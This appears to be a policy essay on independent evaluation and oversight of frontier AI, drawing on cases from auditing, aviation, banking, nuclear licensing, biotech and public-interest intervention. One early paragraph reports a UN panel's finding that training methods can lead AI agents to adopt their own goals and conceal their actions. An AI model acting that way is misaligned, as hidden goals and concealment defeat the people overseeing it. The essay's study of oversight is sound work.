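The International AI Safety Report has already had trouble keeping up with advances in AI. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and it is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The first edition came out in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that by October a yearly report was too slow, and they began publishing updates between editions.

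The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, but not whether governments should want a different kind of AI. The second edition, published in February 2026, treated slower, steady and much faster progress through 2030 as all plausible. That is probably a fair summary of expert opinion, but it gives a minister little basis for challenging a company forecast that specifies a month.

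The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. According to the panel's *FAQ*, they assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, may write briefs on subjects they choose, and don't need UN approval for their findings. They can't set rules or prescribe policy.

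In its first brief, the panel compared the Hugging Face break-in with wider research and concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." But the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, as the panel explains on its page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, so nobody could score the panel's warning against a company's reassurance.

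The members drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and other research. They reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations. The options all concern making AI agents safer, which was a sensible choice for a brief about a break-in, but they don't address the companies' goals.

Salvaggio (2026) makes a different complaint about the panel's broader report of July 2026, arguing in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report obscures people's role in what AI does. If he is right, the panel has weakened its ability to question a plan, because readers who think AI progress simply happens won't ask who chose it.

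The panel could do better in its first comprehensive report, due in 2027. Its mandate includes opportunities, so it could compare a future built around automated AI research with one in which the same computing power goes to medicine or neglected languages. But its members assess existing research and can't compel a developer to provide data, so someone else would have to study those alternatives first. Oxford Political Review points out that large technology companies carry out or fund nearly all major research at the frontier.

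## Whether reviewers stay independent: accounting, aviation and banking

METR needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models. Depending on a company for access, money or expertise may affect how well a reviewer can judge it, though this doesn't make METR's findings wrong. Accounting, aviation and banking have relied on such reviewers for decades, and official inquiries have examined their worst failures.

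### Arthur Andersen and Enron

A listed company must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts, so that investors don't have to take the managers' word for them. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy trader and then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after investors began to learn how much debt and risk it had kept off its books.

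In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing and advised on the partnerships that kept liabilities off the books, so its auditors were judging their own colleagues' work. Enron called this "an integrated audit", and most of its directors thought it was an advantage.

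Andersen's staff had doubts about Enron. Fox News (2015) reports that in February 2001 they discussed Enron's partnerships, estimated that the firm's fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and judged the risks manageable. The next month Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his Enron oversight role at Enron's request. Enron's directors told the subcommittee that they had not known about this or Andersen's other concerns. A senator asked the chair of their audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and added that auditors "would not last very long if they did that."

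Andersen's chief executive argued that Enron brought in less than 1% of the firm's fees, according to the finance magazine CFO, but the partners who handled the account presumably had much more at stake than the firm as a whole. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002), "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He also said it was too early to know whether the fees had influenced Andersen. The Senate inquiry didn't settle that question, because nobody can say what Andersen would have done for a smaller fee.

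### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The U.S. Congress, in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, ended the American accounting profession's regulation of its own audits of listed companies. The act made several changes:

- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified public accountants, and none may share in an accounting firm's profits.
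- A levy on listed companies pays for the board, so audit firms can't cut its funding.
- Auditors may not sell their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and internal auditing.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires and pays the auditor.

The audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, favored requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress only ordered a study. The oversight board revived the idea in 2011 and dropped it after the House of Representatives voted to forbid it. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required a change of audit firm after ten years.

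Audits seem to have improved, though it is hard to say how much the act contributed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, and Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, report further progress since. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The rates also don't describe audits in general. Inspectors review 50 to 60 audits a year at each of the largest firms and choose them by risk, as the National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* explains.

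Better evidence comes from Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), who compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries, such as China, kept the board's inspectors out for years. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors do better work when someone may check it.

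The case for limiting auditors' consulting work is less clear. In a 2002 study, Richard Frankel and colleagues found that companies paying their auditors more for other services were more likely to report profits that just met forecasts, a possible sign of manipulation. Another study that year, by Mark DeFond and colleagues, found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. Congress may still have been right to act, since Andersen's auditors could hardly be neutral about structures their own firm had helped design.

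The oversight board has struggled to stay independent. Between 2015 and 2017 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams. The levy could not prevent such a leak, because the firms the inspectors reviewed were also their best prospective employers.

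The levy doesn't protect the board from politicians either. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, and since a 2010 Supreme Court decision it can remove them without giving a reason. In early 2026 it replaced four of the five, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair is a retired partner of one of the four largest firms, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and the levy by 18.4%, according to Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending, Board Member Pay*. In June the new board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026). An elected government is entitled to change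 a regulator's direction, and some of the rules may have cost more than they were worth, but investors who trusted the board in 2025 now have to reassess it.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Enron was a single case, and the best evidence on how auditors behave when the companies they audit pay them comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to choose and pay a firm to audit them every year. The rules already prevented a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the state pollution board to bar auditors who filed false reports.

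The researchers took 473 plants around two cities and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool: 45,000 rupees, about $900, compared with an average of 24,000 rupees that other plants reported paying.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
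4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The old system produced false reports. At plants that still chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, when only 19% belonged there. Many auditors had probably never taken the measurements, because the usual fee was lower than the cost of taking them.

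Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an accurate report.

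The trial tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show what pooled payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. The reports also had consequences, since the pollution board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. Even so, some false reporting continued.

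Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the trial. India's national audit rules of 2025 follow the evidence less closely. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* welcomes the possibility that auditors will be assigned at random. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors, and that the rules leave fees to later government guidelines.

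### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design sold in the United States, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. They decide whether designs and test results meet FAA rules, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. The FAA relies on them mainly for their expertise. In 2019 its acting head also told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

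Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

An international review led by Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation agency, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough. During development Boeing had made the software much more powerful, but some of the documents the FAA relied on still described the earlier version. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

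The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes how this dependence worked in practice. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, a delay he considered catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found a problem that removing Boeing's employees from the process would not have fixed, which was that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, for example over how well to protect the aircraft's rudder cables.

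The FAA also had warning of the second crash. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Delegation still has defenders. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. American airlines had an extremely good safety record under it. The Boeing employees who knew about the simulator test were also at least in a position to tell someone, whereas a reviewer from outside the company might never have learned of the test.

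Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who represents it, and manufacturers that pressure these employees can face fines. Before the agency delegates work on critical design features, it must review those features and the assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the management of these employees, which made retaliation against them harder but still possible.

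The FAA has also used its powers more forcefully. It stopped letting Boeing sign off individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and began to return part of that authority only in September 2025. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025. So a safety regulator can limit how fast a company works, though the FAA did so only after a visible failure.

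### An investigator that can't give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it can't write a rule, ground an aircraft or fine anyone. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticize the department's agencies, including the FAA. The president nominates its five members for fixed terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress funds the board.

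The board needs manufacturers' expertise as much as the FAA does but, unlike the FAA, limits them to helping establish the facts. Boeing's engineers can join an investigation of a Boeing aircraft, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. The board excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers. When Boeing gave reporters unreleased information about the Alaska Airlines investigation in June 2024, the board stopped sharing investigative information with the company and said it would not let Boeing question witnesses at the coming hearing. The board could do this without losing access to Boeing's evidence because it has subpoena power.

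The board's recommendations are influential partly because it publishes the evidence behind them, usually after an accident that people remember. By law, the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation to the department within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. If another aircraft crashes for the same reason, anyone can see who ignored the recommendation. The board doesn't write the rules, so it has none of its own to defend when it looks for the cause of an accident.

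The NTSB says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure includes easy changes as well as hard ones, and the board itself judges whether a response is acceptable. Expensive changes can take many years. A fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, and that December the board called for measures to make the vapor in fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA issued its final rule in 2008.

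This is encouraging for advisers who can't order a halt, but the NTSB advises a regulator that can ground an aircraft. An AI evaluator mostly advises the company it is evaluating. The board also examines wreckage after an accident, whereas evaluators hope to find problems before they cause harm.

### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervisors work inside large banks for years and see confidential records. They can start with a private letter and go on to formal orders, fines, limits on growth or dividends, and finally withdrawal of the bank's license. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this a better model for AI than auditing, because the bank can't stop paying its supervisor and both sides know what the next step will be. They add that it began without legislation, when New York's banks agreed in the 19th century to let their shared clearing house examine them, and it could expel those that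 failed.

The growth limits do constrain banks. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it fixed the weak controls behind a series of scandals, including the opening of accounts that customers hadn't requested. The limit stayed in place for more than seven years.

Levy funding protects a supervisor's independence only if banks can't switch to another supervisor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American lender could change regulators by changing its type of license. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the crisis, was funded by fees from the lenders it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. A Senate inquiry found in 2011 that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the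 office took almost no formal action before the bank failed in 2008.

Constant contact can also make supervisors deferential. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its bank supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who were reluctant to speak up and too deferential to banks.

Sumit Agarwal and colleagues measured leniency more directly in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-licensed American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how they rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. The difference seemed to come mostly from state examiners' concern for the local economy. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.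 A reviewer with nothing to gain can therefore still go easy on a company because its failure would hurt people nearby. California's officials might be lenient with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same reason.

### Credit Suisse

The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, had many of the advantages that AI evaluators lack. Supervised companies had to fund it through fees and levies, it could demand information, and it could replace a bank's managers or withdraw its license. It watched Credit Suisse closely. By its own account, published in December 2023, FINMA conducted 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022, which led to 382 demands for action, 113 of them about high or critical risks. From 2012 onward, it completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank.

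Credit Suisse went through repeated changes of management and a series of scandals. It lost about $5.5 billion when the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021. Customers withdrew more than 110 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022. Over a weekend in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

FINMA said afterward that it had reached the limits of its legal powers and asked for more, including the power to fine banks and rules holding individual managers responsible. A parliamentary inquiry partly agreed in December 2024. It blamed the bank's leaders above all, but also criticized FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital requirements in 2017, while FINMA was also sending warnings. The relief made the parent company look stronger than it was.

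FINMA also did not use its strongest power, withdrawing Credit Suisse's license, in time. Its reluctance is understandable, because the bank was so important to Switzerland that withdrawing the license could have started the panic FINMA wanted to prevent. That risk made the threat not very credible, and Credit Suisse's managers presumably knew this. The bank also had little to fear from publicity, because Swiss supervisors normally keep proceedings against a bank confidential. Publishing more might have forced changes earlier, but it might also have frightened depositors.

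A government that runs hospitals or defense systems on one developer's models might face a similar problem. It could fairly easily order the company to stop a training run, but shutting down a widely used service would be much harder.

### How the cases compare

| Reviewer | Appointed by | Paid by | Access | Publication | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor since 2002 | The company's audit committee | The company | The company's books | An opinion on the accounts | Can withhold a clean opinion |
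| PCAOB | The SEC | A levy on listed companies and broker-dealers | Audit firms' files | Inspection reports, with some criticisms withheld if the firm fixes them within a year | Can fine or bar auditors |
| Auditor in the Gujarat trial | Random assignment | A central pool | Plant visits | A report to the regulator | None, but the regulator can close a plant |
| Boeing employee representing the FAA | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | An employee's access | Nothing routinely | Can approve or reject work on the FAA's behalf |
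| NTSB | The president and Senate | Congress | Subpoenas, wreckage and company experts | Full reports | None |
| FINMA | The Swiss government | Fees and levies on financial companies | Records and on-site reviews | Little about individual banks | Can issue orders and withdraw a license |

No single factor explains which reviewers did well. FINMA failed despite secure funding and strong powers, while the NTSB often succeeds with no power over companies. Boeing's employee reviewers had excellent access but worked for the company they were reviewing. The PCAOB's record suggests that funding and appointments need separate protection, since a body with a guaranteed levy can still lose most of its members at once.

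In the two most successful arrangements, the Gujarat trial and the NTSB, the people who establish the facts have no financial stake in what they find, and they pass their findings to someone else who can act. That is a reason to separate evaluating AI models from the power to stop them, as long as someone holds that power and has to respond to the findings. The evaluators also need protection from losing access. Under OpenAI's November program, their access depends on a contract, whereas the NTSB can exclude Boeing from an investigation and continue without it.

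### Why AI is harder to review

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, and engineering colleges to check their work. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and random assignment among them might send an interpretability expert to inspect a company's network security. Even if someone independent chose the evaluator, a developer would soon get to know all the possible evaluators.

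An evaluator's mistakes are also harder to prove. Two teams testing a model for deception may disagree because they used different methods, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI systems and how their parts fit together, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and most lacked an external, independent auditor. Even without agreed methods, a second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, which would at least reveal tests the evaluator had not run properly.

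AI systems change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017, and even in those five years the FAA missed an important change to one piece of software. Frontier developers release several models a year. Reviewers in aviation and banking can also learn from decades of accidents and failures, while some of the disasters AI reviewers are trying to prevent have never happened.

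### Rules and purposes

Even an excellent reviewer in these industries would have left many decisions to the company. Andersen was hired to judge whether Enron's accounts were fair, and had no mandate to ask whether Enron should be trading electricity. The FAA decides whether an airliner is safe to fly, but not whether better trains would benefit the public more.

Bank supervisors come closer to judging strategy. The European Central Bank examines whether a bank's business model can stay profitable, and a supervisor may object to a plan that would make the bank fragile. But supervisors are judging whether the bank will survive, and a bank might well survive without doing anything useful. When the Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's size for seven years, the bank still decided which lawful businesses to pursue within the limit.

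## Whether people without technical credentials can change a technical institution

People without technical training have challenged reactor licensing, genetic engineering, drug trials and dam building. Some of them changed how a technical institution worked, though they rarely changed its purpose. A developer could reasonably ask why it should listen to a retired teacher who doesn't know how to train a model, since auditors, aviation engineers and bank examiners know the business they review.

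### The Atomic Energy Commission and Calvert Cliffs

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. The same law let anyone whose interests a reactor license might affect demand a hearing, join it as a party and question witnesses. By the time of a hearing, the AEC's staff and a 15-member committee of reactor experts had usually reviewed the application, according to the federal appeals opinion *515 F.2d 513*.

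The AEC decided what the hearings could cover. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, it had until recently considered only the effects of radiation. A resident who feared that a plant's warm waste water would harm Chesapeake Bay could attend a hearing and be told that the subject was outside its scope.

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions and to consider alternatives. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took eleven months to adopt full rules for applying it. Judge J. Skelly Wright later wrote that this pace did "not indicate overenthusiasm". Under the rules, hearing boards could ignore environmental questions that nobody raised. They had to accept other agencies' word that a plant met environmental standards, and they couldn't consider environmental questions at all if the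 AEC had announced the hearing before March 4, 1971.

Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, sued the AEC over these rules and won in July 1971. *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 1971) held that courts could make agencies follow the act's procedures. The judges wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to raise environmental objections. It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs and consider alternatives. *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971) read the decision as a warning to every federal agency.

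The challengers only had to show that the AEC had skipped a step the law required, which a good lawyer can do without training in physics. They didn't have to prove that the plant would damage the bay, or know more about reactors than the AEC did.

They did not stop the plant. The AEC suspended licensing for 18 months while it revised its rules, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, and then licensed the first Calvert Cliffs reactor in 1974. The court had required the AEC only to consider alternatives, not to choose one. In 1978 the Supreme Court made the limit explicit in another reactor case, *Vermont Yankee*, saying that Congress and the states, not the courts, should decide whether the country uses nuclear power.

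Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency. Critics had complained for years about the AEC's conflict of interest, but their complaints were only part of the reason for the split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon also wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy, and nuclear regulation didn't belong in it.

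### Whether intervention made reactors safer

Supporters of public intervention usually cite the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hearings of 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to flood a reactor core that has lost its normal coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, represented a coalition of the AEC's opponents. Daniel Ford, who had studied economics, did much of its questioning. He got researchers from the AEC's laboratories to say under oath that they doubted the cooling rules their employer was defending. In December 1973 the AEC tightened the rules, among other things lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel during an accident.

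Ford needed physicists to help him prepare, so laypeople didn't achieve this alone. But the decisive evidence came from the AEC's own experts, and the hearing gave outsiders a way to get it on the record.

Critics can point to the Bailly nuclear plant in Indiana, which a utility applied to build beside Lake Michigan in August 1970. Opponents persuaded an appeals court to cancel the construction permit in 1975, lost in the Supreme Court later that year, and kept fighting. The utility gave up in 1981 with little built. Opponents could claim credit for keeping a reactor away from a bad site, and the utility could blame them for eleven wasted years. Both claims are hard to test because high interest rates, weaker demand for electricity and new safety rules also delayed or ended many American reactors in those years.

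After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC commissioned an inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. Its report called the licensing process "a sham" as a public forum for resolving safety issues. By the time of a hearing, the NRC's staff and the utility had usually settled the important questions. Outsiders' intervention seems to have helped most when they could question experts about a problem common to many reactors. When they could only contest one plant at a time, delay was often their most effective tactic.

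### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

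The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The scientists agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, published guidelines that followed this approach in June 1976. The scientists had shown unusual restraint by pausing their own work before anyone was hurt, but the people who wanted to do the experiments had also decided which objections to discuss.

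Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon raised other concerns. Harvard planned a laboratory there for experiments at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. The city council held two packed hearings and voted 5–4 on July 7 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The members, none of them a molecular biologist, included a structural engineer, a nurse who was also a social worker, a doctor and a businessman who had been mayor.

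The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council made almost all of the board's recommendations law the next month.

| | Asilomar | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | The scientists who organized the meeting | The city council |
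| What was the question? | How to do the experiments safely | Whether P3 research would endanger public health in the city |
| Who answered it? | About 140 participants, nearly all scientists | A small board of residents |
| What did they decide? | To resume most experiments with matching precautions | To allow the research with some extra precautions |
| What followed? | NIH guidelines for the research it funded | A city law and a permanent oversight committee |

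Cambridge arguably spent seven months reaching the scientists' answer. The board didn't catch a danger that the experts had missed, and NIH later relaxed its guidelines as the feared accidents did not happen. But many scientists had worried that frightened residents would ban the work, and the residents did not. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. Wald thought it had "exercised sober judgement".

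The city law also made changes that Asilomar had not. It required each institution's safety committee to include representatives of the laboratory technicians, who would be among the first exposed to an escaped microbe. It also applied to everyone doing such research in Cambridge, including the private biotechnology companies that arrived later, while NIH could only set conditions for institutions that took its money.

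The city kept a citizens' committee to oversee the research. Erik Dahl reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977) that three former members of the review board advised the committee to conduct a broad review. But the board's terms covered only public health in the city, and neither the board nor the council ever decided whether genetic engineering was a good use of public money or who should own what came of it.

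### AIDS activists and drug trials

People with AIDS had an advantage that opponents of reactors lacked, because researchers couldn't run a trial without patients. *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, by the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995), examines how activists used that advantage.

In the mid-1980s, AIDS activists mostly attacked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approving drugs too slowly. Then they realized that faster approval would achieve little while there were so few drugs to approve, and turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that designed the trials. Demonstrations outside the FDA in 1988 and NIH in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people. The demonstrations got officials' attention, but protest alone could not correct the entry criteria for a drug trial.

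Some AIDS activists learned the science. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter for a film company who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't know. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP, the best-known activist group. One virologist told Epstein that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. Brenda Lein, who went to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, read a foot-high stack of papers about ten times before it began to make sense.

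The activists' best arguments concerned problems that patients understood better than researchers did. Many trials excluded people who had already taken another drug, because researchers wanted results without confounding factors. One activist, Terry Sutton, was going blind from an infection and couldn't join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight, because he had tried a different one. Activists pointed out that such rules also damaged the data, because desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them. A trial could therefore have confounding factors that its records didn't show.

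This argument predated the activists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use carefully selected patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which resemble ordinary medical practice. By taking a side in an existing dispute, the activists gained allies whom researchers already respected. They helped persuade researchers to admit a wider range of patients to trials and let participants take other medicines. They also became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. *AIDS and Objectivity*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Epstein's later book, says the conflicts over AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, helped transform how the FDA works.

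Epstein shows that activists changed how researchers ran trials, but not that more patients survived as a result. He also reports that the leading treatment activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, though drug users, women and people with hemophilia also had AIDS. A divide opened between "lay expert" activists, who could talk to scientists, and "lay lay" activists, who couldn't. One former activist told him that she had only ever represented activists, not people with AIDS.

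Gaining knowledge also changed the activists. As hopes for a quick cure faded, some who had attacked strict trials began to want them. In 1994 Harrington's new organization, the Treatment Action Group, asked the FDA to require a large trial before approving the drug saquinavir, which infuriated other activists. The experts may have won the group over, or the group may have learned that the experts were right about something. A company or agency that invites critics in should expect both kinds of change.

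Drug companies still decided which compounds to develop, but protesters changed the price of one drug. In September 1989, days after ACT UP members disrupted trading at the New York Stock Exchange, Burroughs Wellcome cut the price of its drug AZT by 20%.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and dams, and its legal immunities make it hard to sue. In the late 1980s, people along India's Narmada River campaigned against a dam the Bank was financing. In 1992 an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own resettlement and environmental policies, and members of the US Congress threatened to withhold funding. The Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993. It was the first independent body of its kind at an international organization, according to Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way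 It Manages Complaints* (2026), by two legal academics who helped set up the Panel.

Two or more people in the area of a World Bank project can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. They don't need a lawyer or a technical qualification, but they must first raise the matter with the Bank's staff. The Panel's three members then decide whether to recommend an investigation, which the Bank's board must approve. The Panel investigates only the Bank's conduct, not that of the government building the project.

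The first obstacle for residents is finding out that the Panel exists. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) notes that borrowers don't have to tell residents about it, and that residents may not know the Bank is paying for the project. The task force also found the Panel's entry rules more complex and restrictive than those of similar bodies at other development banks.

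Even complainants who win have little control over the remedy. The Panel can find that the Bank broke its rules but, unlike its counterparts elsewhere, can't recommend what to do about it. The Bank's management writes an action plan and the board approves it, according to the Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025), so the managers whose conduct the Panel criticized draft the response. The Panel has limited authority to check whether they carry it out. One complainant told the task force that a plan had not resolved the concerns that mattered most to the communities involved.

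The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Cases Receipt* lists 192 complaints about projects in 58 countries. The Panel registered 133 and investigated 43, about 22% of all complaints. Some of the rest fell outside its mandate, and staff may have resolved others early. The first complaint, in 1994, concerned Arun III, a large dam planned in Nepal. The Panel found problems with the Bank's compliance with its own policies, and the Bank's president withdrew support in August 1995, before the Bank had lent the money. In 2000 the Panel criticized a plan to resettle poor farmers on land in western China where Tibetans and Mongolians lived. China gave up the loan and said it would pay for the project itself.

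The record since then is uneven. *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*, by the advocacy group Bank Information Center, describes a Bolivian road project in which the Panel traced harm to management's failure to follow its policies. The communities say they have received no redress. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, a sister body that handles complaints about the Bank's private-sector lending, has found fault with the financing of a coal plant in India. Inter Press Service reports that the Bank's private lending arm ignored the finding.

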